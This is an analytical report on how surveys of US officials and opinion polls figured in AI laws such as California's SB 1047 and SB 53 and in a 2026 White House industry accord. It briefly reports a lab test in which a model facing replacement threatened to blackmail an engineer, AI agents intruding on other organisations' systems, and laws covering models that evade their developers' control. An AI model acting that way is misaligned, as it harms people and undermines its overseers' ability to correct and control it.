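In spring 2022 and spring 2023, the non-profit CivicPulse surveyed random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) analyses 524 complete responses from the first round and 504 from the second. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. About 57% of the officials were Republicans or leaned Republican. The places they served were somewhat larger and more Democratic than average, and officials who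 replied may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Each official rated ten of 17 things that AI might change between 2025 and 2050. The table shows ten of the 17, with both years combined.

| What AI might change | Expected change | Share of officials |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Increase | 83% |
| Misinformation | Increase | 69% |
| Data privacy and security | Worsen | 64% |
| Innovation in the US | Increase | 62% |
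| Political polarization | Increase | 59% |
| Likelihood of a war between great powers | Increase | 56% |
| Strength of US democracy | Decrease | 53% |
| Transport and infrastructure | Improve | 51% |
| Number of wars worldwide | Increase | 49% |
| Number of jobs | Decrease | 48% |

Neither extinction nor loss of control was among the 17 items. The closest item to a catastrophe was a great-power war, but people start such wars, so the answers don't show whether officials worry about AI acting by itself. Officials also gave only the direction of the change they expected, not its size or whether they would welcome it. An official who thought AI would raise the chance of war very slightly gave the same kind of answer as one who expected a war. A mayor who wants more street cameras could expect surveillance to increase and be pleased about it.

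The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce threats to humanity's long-term future, funded the survey. This evidently didn't lead the researchers to include extinction in their questionnaire, although critics of AI Impacts suspected that such funding has that effect. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that the items reflect their own priorities and may not cover everything that worries officials.

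The survey's list of possible federal policies has a similar gap. Regulation to ensure that "deployed AI systems are safe, robust, and fair" had the support of 72% of the officials who rated it. Someone who cares only about biased hiring software could support that policy, and so could someone who fears losing control of AI. The wording also doesn't clearly cover a dangerous system that a company is still testing.

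Opinion on two general questions changed a great deal after ChatGPT.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change on any of the 17 specific impacts. One possible reason is that officials had new worries that weren't on the list and could express them only in the general question. Another is that the main analysis counted "don't know" answers as neutral. When the researchers instead treated those answers as missing and estimated what the officials would have said, combined scores for expected benefits fell significantly between the two years, and the score for harms to the wider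 country and the world rose. So at least some of the apparent stability comes from how the researchers coded "don't know" answers.

The officials also explained their answers about 2100 in their own words, and those explanations would be a better place than the list to look for fears about loss of control. Before the question about 2100, a randomly chosen group of officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive that year. This reminder raised the average answer by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the reminder didn't mention any danger, the result doesn't show how officials would react to a question that did.

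Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI. Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about its effects on physical health and quality of life, but less supportive of regulation in general and of most of the specific policies. The party gap therefore seems to reflect views of government more than views of AI. If so, a poll showing that voters are worried about AI won't necessarily change the mind of a Republican official who opposes regulation, because that official may well be worried already.

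### State legislators, aides and other policymakers

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a smaller survey of state legislators from the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were 65% of the sample and 54% of all state legislators. Offices that answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than the rest, so the survey is a poor guide to how salient AI was in statehouses.

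When officials had to choose between two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were "a major concern", and the rest chose the statement that these risks would not be too difficult to address. Nearly all (96%) agreed that AI needs careful management, but that statement is hard to disagree with. The parties differed more on methods. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, while 53% of Republicans preferred government monitoring and incentives without formal rules.

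The questionnaire introduced AI with examples such as spam filters, skin-cancer diagnosis and facial recognition. It later asked about five uses, including autonomous weapons that might lead to "a reckless arms race", but not about extinction or loss of control. Jacobson and colleagues took many questions word for word from an earlier study of public and expert opinion so that they could compare the answers. Reusing questions is good practice, but a risk left out of surveys of the public can then be left out of surveys of legislators too.

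The newer surveys are mostly about who should make AI rules and whether Congress will pass any. In February 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) publicised a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey in which 57% of congressional aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The word "reasonable" must have increased support for that option, but Common Sense Media had also found that a large majority of voters favoured rules at both levels.

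In an April survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% of respondents thought the current Congress, which sits until January 2027, was likely to pass a federal AI framework. 48% thought it was likely to pass the Farm Bill, and 43% thought it was likely to pass protections for children online. These are predictions, so they don't show how much respondents wanted a framework or why.

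Forty of Ohio's 132 legislators answered six questions about AI in March 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most used AI in their work but were confused and undecided about how to regulate it and who should do so. Similarly, just over half of the officials in the survey of local officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

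One recent survey does ask about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, says it aimed to learn how policymakers, military planners and technical experts judge the probability of losing control as governments adopt more advanced AI. The survey had 111 respondents (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. People who work in national security also think about disasters as part of their job, so their answers can't be taken to represent those of legislators who spend most of their time on schools and roads.

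Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers back a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Signing up in public takes more commitment than telling a pollster about a concern, so this is decent evidence that the risk is salient to those lawmakers. But they are fewer than one in ten members of the two houses of Parliament, and a list of supporters can't show how many of the others disagree, have no view or never heard from the campaign.

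### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested whether stories or expert information would interest state legislators more. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they sent each of more than 7,300 legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some, as a control, only described the think tank. Within each group, half the emails emphasised technological competition and half emphasised ethics. Every email also included an invitation to a webinar on AI.

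Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, counted an office as engaged if it clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, and they concluded that the two were equally effective. Emails with an ethical framing did as well as those with an economic one. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

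These are relative increases. If 5% of the control group had engaged, for example, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%. A click doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and it may have come from an aide.

One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Nobody can tell a true story of that kind about human extinction, so campaigners who warn of catastrophe have to rely on hypothetical stories, expert opinion or poll results. The experiment did not test hypothetical catastrophes or polls.

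Legislators also notice public discussion outside polls. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress tended to do so afterwards. This held for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethical and social risks, a category that included safety. The analysis can't prove that the public caused the change, and Twitter users didn't represent voters as a whole. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that public worry about AI's dangers reaches Congress on its own, which may be why campaigners pay for polls.

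### How well politicians know their voters

A poll can correct a legislator's beliefs about voters only if those beliefs are wrong, as they often are on subjects other than AI. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues. The study found that politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and that Republicans accounted for much of the error. In an earlier version of the research, described by Good Authority, the error was more than 20 percentage points among conservative politicians and several points among liberal ones. A follow-up survey found no sign that campaigns or elections had made politicians' estimates more accurate.

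If politicians make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate support for regulating it. They may not, because AI regulation doesn't yet divide voters by party as clearly as many older issues do. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Alexander Furnas, which found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures also tend to assume the public agrees with them. Officials who assume this would be fairly accurate about AI regulation in general, since most of the local officials favoured it and so do most voters. They could make large errors about catastrophic risk, where officials' own views are much less clear.

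Dreksler and colleagues suggest studying such errors as climate researchers have, by comparing support for action with people's estimates of that support. Similar work on AI could help people who want to organise around the issue. For legislators, researchers could ask each one to estimate support for a policy in their district and then poll the district.

Officials' estimates of public opinion can be checked against a poll only if the question they were asked matches the poll's exactly. Suppose a legislator thinks that 40% of voters want to ban more powerful AI systems until research proves them safe. The AI Policy Institute found 63% support for a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The legislator's guess is far too low compared with the first figure and far too high compared with the second, so nobody could say it was wrong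 without knowing which alternative the legislator had in mind.

It is also unclear how much correcting politicians' misperceptions changes their opinions or votes. In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, legislators who received expert research on the costs of policy proposals developed more accurate beliefs, and their positions became more closely related to those beliefs. But Adam Thal found, according to the Niskanen Center, that politicians overestimate how many constituents struggle financially and that correcting them doesn't change their opinions. Thal's result doesn't settle whether correction changes votes, because politicians can vote as their constituents want without agreeing with them. A Scholars Strategy Network brief on Broockman and Skovron's early work calls it "an open question" whether more accurate perceptions would change policy.

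A poll on whether to regulate AI at all will often confirm what an official already believes. Officials can learn more from polls on narrower questions, such as who should pay for safety testing, because many feel unsure of the subject and may have no prior estimate of public opinion. That uncertainty also makes them more dependent on whoever wrote the question. A legislator who has already decided how to vote can quote a favourable percentage without having learned anything from it. Researchers could test how often polls inform legislators by asking them to guess a result before they see it, then checking whether those who guessed wrong go on to vote differently.

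## How poll results have been used in lawmaking

Nobody seems to have tested how polls affect AI laws, so the best evidence is who quoted them, when and for what. The strongest sign of use would be a poll cited in a bill or in the official analysis that legislators get before a vote. A legislator quoting a poll in debate or to a reporter is weaker evidence, and a lobbyist or campaigner quoting one is weaker still. The weakest sign is that a poll came out while a bill was pending. None of this shows that a poll changed a vote, since legislators, staff and campaigners can look for a helpful number after making up their minds.

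The table gives the strongest use on record for the main cases.

| Proposal | Strongest use of a poll | Subject of that poll | What the proposal covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Campaigners on both sides, before the Assembly vote | Catastrophic harm on one side, fines and lost jobs on the other | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Passed, then vetoed |
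| Other California AI bills, 2024 | A legislator, speaking to a reporter | AI risks in general | Deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms | Newsom signed more than a dozen |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | None in the final committee analysis | – | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Law |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Campaigners, before the Senate vote | Children and states' powers | Nearly all state AI laws | Struck out, 99–1 |
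| British law on the most powerful AI, 2025 | Campaigners, alongside a statement by lawmakers | Proof of safety and smarter-than-human AI | The same | No law at the time |
| Sanders–Casar bill, US, 2026 | Published while the bill was pending | The bill itself | A pause and a ban on superintelligence | No law by the end of October |

### SB 1047 in the legislature

The California Senate first approved SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, according to Bustamante, who followed the bill for the European Audiovisual Observatory. David Binder Research was still interviewing people that day for the earliest of the eight polls on the bill, so none of the polls can have influenced this vote, the most one-sided the bill received on the floor.

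In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* called regulation especially urgent because of the "existential risks" that many people see in AI. As support, the committee's staff quoted the open letter that called for a six-month pause and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and they named famous signatories such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They also included part of a letter from the Center's lobbying arm, which had paid for the May poll. That excerpt is about public safety and national security and doesn't mention the 77% support, though the staff may have left out a passage that did.

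Campaigners used polls more in the summer. On 23 July the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised AIPI's first result as "broad and overwhelming support". It also reported that 64% of respondents who worked in the tech industry supported the bill and 17% opposed it. This figure was useful to a group fighting tech lobbyists, but tech workers must have been a small part of the sample of 1,000.

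Both sides had new polls just before the Assembly voted in late August. The Chamber of Commerce got Politico's California newsletter to report its poll, which showed opponents of the bill ahead, before publishing the full results. The newsletter also mentioned polling that had found strong support for the bill. A reporter for The American Prospect obtained the Chamber's full results, and the Chamber posted them later that day. The two pollsters had described the bill in very different terms, but a busy legislator could have concluded that the polls cancelled each other out.

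The Assembly's initial count was 41 to 9, with at least two Republicans in favour, and the final count was 48 to 16. The Senate then approved the amended bill by 30 votes to 9. Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine between May and August, while the support AIPI reported among Californians rose from 59% to 70%. Most of the new opponents may have come from the seven senators who hadn't voted in May, since the bill lost only two supporters, but the votes still provide no evidence that the polls were winning over senators.

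After one of the floor votes, a California State Senate press release from Wiener's office quoted Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. "The vast majority of Californians support this bill", Calvin said, adding that it was great to see lawmakers agree. This was a campaigner using polling in a legislator's press release, and it came too late to affect that vote.

On one question, lawmakers gave a company's request more weight than a poll result. In AIPI's early-August poll, 69% of voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. About ten days later, Wiener amended the bill so that the attorney general could sue only if critical harm had already happened or was imminent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic had requested this change and that it made the bill much less protective. The amended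 bill still required safety plans before any harm.

Opponents of the bill claimed that developers would have to prove that no use of their models could cause a catastrophe. The bill at that point asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this didn't mean certainty. Lawmakers nevertheless replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the false claim probably played a role. If so, opponents' description of the bill had a more visible effect on its text than any poll result did.

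### The veto

Before Governor Gavin Newsom decided on SB 1047, a joint poll by AIPI and Dean Ball had found that a majority of voters supported the bill even after hearing arguments from both sides. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention polls or what Californians wanted. It refers to the public several times, but only as people to protect or as people whom the bill might give "a false sense of security".

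Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He may have had other reasons, but polling could do little to settle the ones he gave. Voters' support for safety tests, for example, doesn't show whether they think the law should single out models by cost.

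The veto message also lists the harms that other bills addressed that year, including deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work. Much the same worries rank highest when pollsters offer people a list. Newsom signed more than a dozen such bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic harm. SB 1047 also faced much stronger industry opposition than the others, so the type of risk may have had little to do with the veto. His decisions therefore don't establish that he followed the polls on ordinary harms and ignored them on catastrophic ones.

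Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, did cite polls in support of those other bills. She told a reporter in August that "this is polling at astronomical rates" and that communities wanted protection from the risks of AI. KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session* followed her remark with a Pew finding that 67% of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more that government regulation wouldn't go far enough than that it would go too far. Bauer-Kahan was talking about AI bills in general, and her own included one on digital copies of dead performers and one on discrimination by automated systems. Neither her remark nor Pew's question was about catastrophe.

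### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li and two other academics and policy leaders to recommend rules for the most powerful models. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. It passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that it became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

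The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's final analysis, *SB 53* (2025), cites no polls, though it is the kind of document in which a poll citation would count most. It relies on the expert group's report, an international scientific review and laboratory tests. In one test, researchers told an AI model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The staff noted that experts disagree considerably about how dangerous such behaviour is. As printed in the analysis, Anthropic's letter of support and the joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group don't cite polls either, although the Chamber and TechNet had both commissioned polls on AI policy by then.

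The law is unusually explicit about loss of control. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control" of its developer or user. Developers must also report to the state if loss of control causes death or injury.

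The polls on SB 1047 came closest to covering the first two kinds of incident, since AIPI warned respondents of biological weapons and cyberattacks in its question. The polls didn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control, so Californians' answers to AIPI about the earlier bill can't support this part of SB 53. The committee relies on experts and tests to argue for it.

SB 53's threshold of 50 people is also far below human extinction, and an accident the size of a small plane crash could qualify. People who tell pollsters that AI will never wipe out humanity might still want the law, and those who fear extinction might think it far too weak. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks but doesn't set the standards they must meet.

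A change in public opinion isn't needed to explain why SB 53 became law when SB 1047 didn't. Lawmakers had removed the independent audits, applied the main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber said it would oppose it without further changes. Another California State Senate press release from Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing into law safety practices that some companies had already adopted voluntarily. Newsom himself had asked for the expert report, which made the bill harder for him to reject.

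New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025. According to the California committee, it defined the risks similarly to SB 53. The legislature's version required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. As in California, the amendments kept the catastrophic risk provisions but reduced the penalties, in this case to $1 million and $3 million. The 72-hour limit also remained. A poll showing support for "safety rules" would have been equally good evidence for either version of the act.

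### The federal ban on state AI laws

The polls on the federal ban are a better example of campaigners trying to influence a particular vote. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A week later, with the bill before the Senate, Common Sense Media published its poll, and its founder, James Steyer, said the American people "hate" the ban. The group had already led 77 organisations in asking Congress to reject it.

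Most of the poll's headline results were about children. Of the voters surveyed, 93% were concerned about children seeing highly sexualised AI content, and 86% preferred an approach focused on protecting young people online, compared with 7% who put growth and innovation first. When told that a ban on state laws could roll back protections for children, 70% said Congress should not impose one, 11 points more than the share who opposed the provision itself. The questions aren't the same, but mentioning protections for children probably increased opposition.

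Common Sense Media also tried to show that politicians could lose support over the ban. It reported that 52% of voters said the ban made them less likely to support the budget bill, while 15% said it made them more likely to. Such answers are a poor guide to how people will behave, because anyone who dislikes a provision can say it makes them less likely to support the bill, even if they already opposed it. Republican voters opposed the ban by 50% to 31%, which may have mattered more because their party controlled the Senate.

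On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The poll can't explain that margin, because a party whose voters split 50 to 31 doesn't normally vote almost unanimously. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected, and a compromise between two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had just collapsed. By then the ban had no chance of surviving, and even Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. The poll belongs in the third grade, as campaign material, and was at most one of many pressures.

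But Blackburn's argument did match the poll's subject. She said Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own laws on privacy and children's online safety. The federal ban would have covered far more than that. It would have threatened SB 53, which was then going through the California legislature, and the RAISE Act, which was waiting for Hochul's decision. Both dealt with catastrophic risk, but they benefited from a fight that campaigners and senators had largely conducted over children.

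Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and both sides published more polls. TechNet's poll found a large majority for a single national policy, while the Institute for Family Studies found most voters against a ban. Congress left the ban out of the defence bill too. In December, despite the polls that had found majorities against a ban, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the government to challenge state AI laws in court. The order had less force than the law Congress had declined to pass.

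In 2026, at least one campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project, defended laws using a poll that named the same risk as the laws did. The poll, conducted in Jay Obernolte's district, put pressure on a single legislator and tested support for those laws more directly than any question about children.

### British campaign polls

British campaigners have asked much more directly about the most powerful systems. In January 2025, YouGov polled British adults for the campaign group ControlAI and found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI released the results in February together with a statement by 16 lawmakers, who called for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The group's list of supporters in Parliament has since grown to more than 125.

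Here a campaign group, ControlAI, used the poll to promote a campaign that legislators supported. The lawmakers may have signed because of the poll, or ControlAI may have approached people who already agreed and used the poll to publicize their support. The growing list of signatories suggests that the campaign has been persuasive, but ControlAI has also briefed members of Parliament on the risks, and those briefings could easily matter more than any poll result.

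The 60% support for a ban is also more informative than the 87% support for requiring proof of safety. Hardly anyone would say that companies should be free to release products they can't show to be safe, so one would expect a figure like 87% for almost any risky technology. A ban has an obvious downside, and it is also closer to the law that ControlAI wants. The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but its government still hadn't introduced a bill when the poll came out, so the promise and an 87% majority had not been enough to make regulation a priority.

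### The polls of September 2026

In early September 2026, insiders at leading AI companies warned publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction. On 9 September, *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, reported that critics were accusing Congress of ignoring the insiders. The next day, the site published a poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill combined a pause in AI development with a ban on superintelligence, according to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

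Unusually, the poll and the proposal were about the same policy. But someone who liked the pause and had no opinion on superintelligence could still have backed the bill, so the 68% doesn't show support for both parts. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in a later survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Opposition to building such AI is presumably at least as common as support for banning it. The samples and wording differ, but the pause probably attracted some of the 68%.

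Politico's poll came out a few days later. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, is the only senator quoted alongside it in the coverage. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put his words, "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", directly under its headline. Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing to prevent "grave harm", but he doesn't mention extinction or the poll in the quotation. An editor may have paired his words with the poll, so this counts as a poll published at the same time as his statement.

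Even if Van Hollen had cited the 63%, it would be hard to separate the effect of the poll from that of the warnings. Landymore described the result as Americans believing what AI leaders say about the dangers of their own technology. If that is right, the insiders influenced both the public and the senators, whose views would have shifted together even without the poll.

The White House's response is just as hard to connect to the polls. At the end of September, Trump held a summit with leaders of AI companies, including Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. It came about two weeks after Politico's interviews, but also after the insiders' warnings. Mousicos wrote on 30 October that the administration had largely backed away from regulating AI and that no federal AI law had passed. By then Bull had reported AP-NORC's finding that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that finding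 could support almost any response, from a pause to job training.

### Large majorities and organised opponents

It is hard to find a law on catastrophic AI risk that a poll about catastrophe clearly helped to pass. SB 1047, the bill with the most polling, failed. SB 53 passed, but the official case for it was based on expert opinion. The best-publicised poll that helped defeat the federal ban was mostly about children. People who want laws against catastrophic risk have evidently benefited from concerns about other issues.

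The groups that registered support for SB 53 did not have to agree on which AI danger mattered most. They included the Future of Life Institute and other organisations concerned with extinction, but also the California Federation of Labor Unions, a local council of iron workers, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. A legislator could vote for the bill to please unions or parents without having any view on whether AI might escape human control.

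The Chamber used the fear of job losses to oppose SB 1047, while unions that worry about AI replacing workers supported its successor. CBS News summarised its September 2026 poll by saying that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned that AI may take jobs. A legislator who reads only that summary might be more likely to write a bill about layoffs than one about loss of control, although the same poll found that most Americans worry about AI harming people on its own.

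Low salience is a good explanation for why large public majorities so often don't lead to laws. The Argument's poll showed that few voters name AI among their top issues, and a governor loses little by vetoing a bill that most people support if hardly any of them will remember the veto when they vote. The 58% opposition to superintelligence would support Mousicos's suggestion that fear of AI could steer the midterm elections only if people also put the issue ahead of prices or health care.

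The opponents of SB 1047, by contrast, cared a great deal about the bill. The American Prospect reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, and that the start-up investor Y Combinator formally lobbied in California for the first time. Eight Democratic members of Congress from the state signed a letter urging a veto. Three of them, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, had received about $4.2 million from AI companies, their investors and software firms that belonged to groups opposed to the bill, counting only their largest career donors. The donations don't prove why anyone signed the letter.

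But low salience can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made SB 53 just as easy to veto. By 2025, the opposition had weakened. When voters aren't watching closely, organised groups have more influence, and a bill can pass quietly if enough of them support it or stop fighting it. The same thing may be happening in Illinois, where the state Senate voted overwhelmingly in May 2026 for a bill on catastrophic risk modelled on the New York and California laws. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists were among those urging legislators to follow that model.

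## How poll results have figured in company commitments

AI companies have changed rules for their chatbots after consulting the public, and some have made promises to communities that don't want data centres. No commitment on catastrophic risk is known to have come from a poll. The one most likely to have done so is the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, after two weeks of polls on extinction and the pace of AI.

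### The White House accord

The one-page accord is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI each promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intrude on other organisations' systems |
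| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown and independent auditors |
| 13–15 September | Public First interviews people for Politico's poll on AI destroying humanity |
| About 18 September | CBS News publishes its poll on slowing AI down |
| Week of 21 September | Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has the idea for an accord |
| 29 September | Donald Trump and the companies sign it |
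| 30 September | Quinnipiac publishes its poll on human survival and safety standards |

Amodei asked for auditors the day before Politico's interviews began, so that poll can't have been the source of the idea. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that he thought AI was advancing too fast for researchers to continue safely. An Anthropic employee had quit over such concerns a few days earlier. Quinnipiac's finding that 86% supported independent safety standards came out too late to prompt the accord. But the companies had plenty of earlier polls and may have commissioned private ones, so public worry could still have influenced them more generally.

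The accord's first draft came from Zuckerberg, who had kept his distance from the calls for a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to him as well. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, he had been talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Johnson's party faced midterm elections within weeks, so he had good reason to know what voters thought of AI, but whether he and Zuckerberg discussed that is unknown.

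The signatories discussed the public in terms of trust. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is responsible for developing its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", a phrase that mentions customers before the public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence, and Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned". A company can want trust without having seen a survey, so these statements are not evidence that polls influenced the accord.

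OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the most direct connection between public worry and company caution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal* that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the summit. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress and had to be able to make confident claims about safety, "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". But this was one remark, made after the decision, and the reported reason for the halt was safety. Rugaber and colleagues also describe the White House meeting as "aimed at addressing Americans' fears", which is their own description and not a quotation from the government or the companies.

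The accord's wording resembles the summer's news more than the polls. Companies must watch for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The behavior this forbids is close to what the companies' agents had just done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Pollsters had asked whether AI might destroy humanity and whether companies should slow down. The accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development, although pace was the subject on which the polls agreed most. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) counts five national polls that year in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

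Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said they wanted a slower pace, so the omission wasn't due to ignorance of the demand. Trump opposed a slowdown, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The text is consistent with both a cynical reading, that audits were an easy way to calm the public without slowing down, and a more generous one, that audits were all that six rivals and a reluctant president could agree on in a week.

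In December, the companies added deadlines to their commitments. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they must have an internal team, an outside auditor and a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement at some length but doesn't mention public opinion.

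These pledges fall well short of what the 86% supported, which was requiring companies to meet independent standards. Under the accord, the companies write their own standards and then pay someone to check them. That arrangement depends on people trusting the companies, but in the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

### The companies' safety frameworks

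Several of the companies also publish frameworks that set out when a model needs extra safeguards. In the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI had in force in 2025, this depended on what the model could do in tests, not on poll results. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to add safeguards before releasing it.

The companies don't seem to have followed polls when choosing which dangers to list, though public opinion could still affect those choices. Both frameworks covered biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Neither had a threshold for job losses, which people mention far more often than those two dangers when they say what worries them about AI. The companies picked dangers that they thought could be catastrophic and that they could test for.

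### Data centres

Public opposition has had a much more visible effect on promises about local costs. After the September summit, Trump said the executives had agreed to address opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. He said data centres were going to be "very popular" and that companies would have to build overseas or elsewhere if the opposition continued. This is Trump's account of what the companies promised. It includes no amounts, and its wording would allow each company to choose either measure.

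Microsoft, which attended the summit but didn't sign the accord, had made a more specific promise in January 2026, which was to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise other customers' bills. It presented this as part of an answer to communities' concerns.

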